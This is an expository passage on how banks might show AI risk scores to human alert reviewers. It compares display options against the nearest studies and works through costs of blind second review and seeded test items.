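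### Choosing a display for recorded decisions

No study described here compared these options on bank alerts where reviewers faced real consequences. The table shows the closest test of each option separately from what is still only a recommendation.

| Option | Nearest test | Still only a recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hide the score | Seeing AI probabilities did not improve radiologists' average accuracy | Hiding scores on weak flags while keeping them on file |
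| Show a band or one cut-off | One cut-off helped loan specialists; two others did not | Using bands when misses cost far more than false alarms |
| Give reasons without a score | Laboratory studies of AI explanations had mixed results | Using reasons alone to make reviewers check the file |
| Decide first, then see the score | Mock jurors blamed the radiologist less | Using this order to catch more positives |
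| Blind second review | Pairs of screeners found far more eligible studies than one alone | Applying it to dismissed alerts |
| Seeded test items | Extra test cases in breast screening did no better than a second reader | Using them to measure defensive decisions |

**Showing reasons without scores** could make review better or worse. The Allegheny tool gave no reasons, and De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest that showing its inputs might have helped workers notice the fault. It might also have persuaded them that they didn't need to open the original records. A bank that tries this should give reasons a reviewer can check, such as "first payment to this company", and link to the evidence.

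**Blind second review**, in which the second reviewer sees neither the score nor the first decision, is easier to justify for high-scoring dismissed items than for low-scoring ones. Rechecking the roughly 570 dismissed items that score at least 0.10 would cost about $28,600. If the second reviewer also detected 95% of positives, independently of the first, the recheck would find 21 more positives at about $1,340 each.

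Suppose each reviewer recognises only half of the 40 positives among the items that score below 0.10. The first reviewer would dismiss 980 items, including 20 positives. Having a second reviewer recheck all 980 would cost $49,000 and find ten more positives, at $4,900 each, which isn't worth it if a miss costs $2,500. Rechecking a random sample would cost less, and reviewers would still know that someone might reopen any case they closed. De-Arteaga and her co-authors cite research in which accountability to other people reduced automation bias, though not in a bank.

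**Seeded test items** could measure both distortions that logged decisions may cause. The organisation would show reviewers old cases with known outcomes and deliberately wrong scores. The fault in Allegheny displayed wrong scores by accident. Some confirmed positives would show 4%, to test whether reviewers dismiss them because the score would excuse a miss. Some items confirmed as harmless would show 60%, to test whether reviewers escalate them to protect themselves. Because the cases are old, a wrong answer would not harm any customer.

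The organisation would have to tell staff that such tests exist, and mark the test items in its records so that nobody files a report on them. It should also count both kinds of error when judging reviewers. If managers punish only dismissed positives, reviewers will still have good reason to escalate whenever the score is high.
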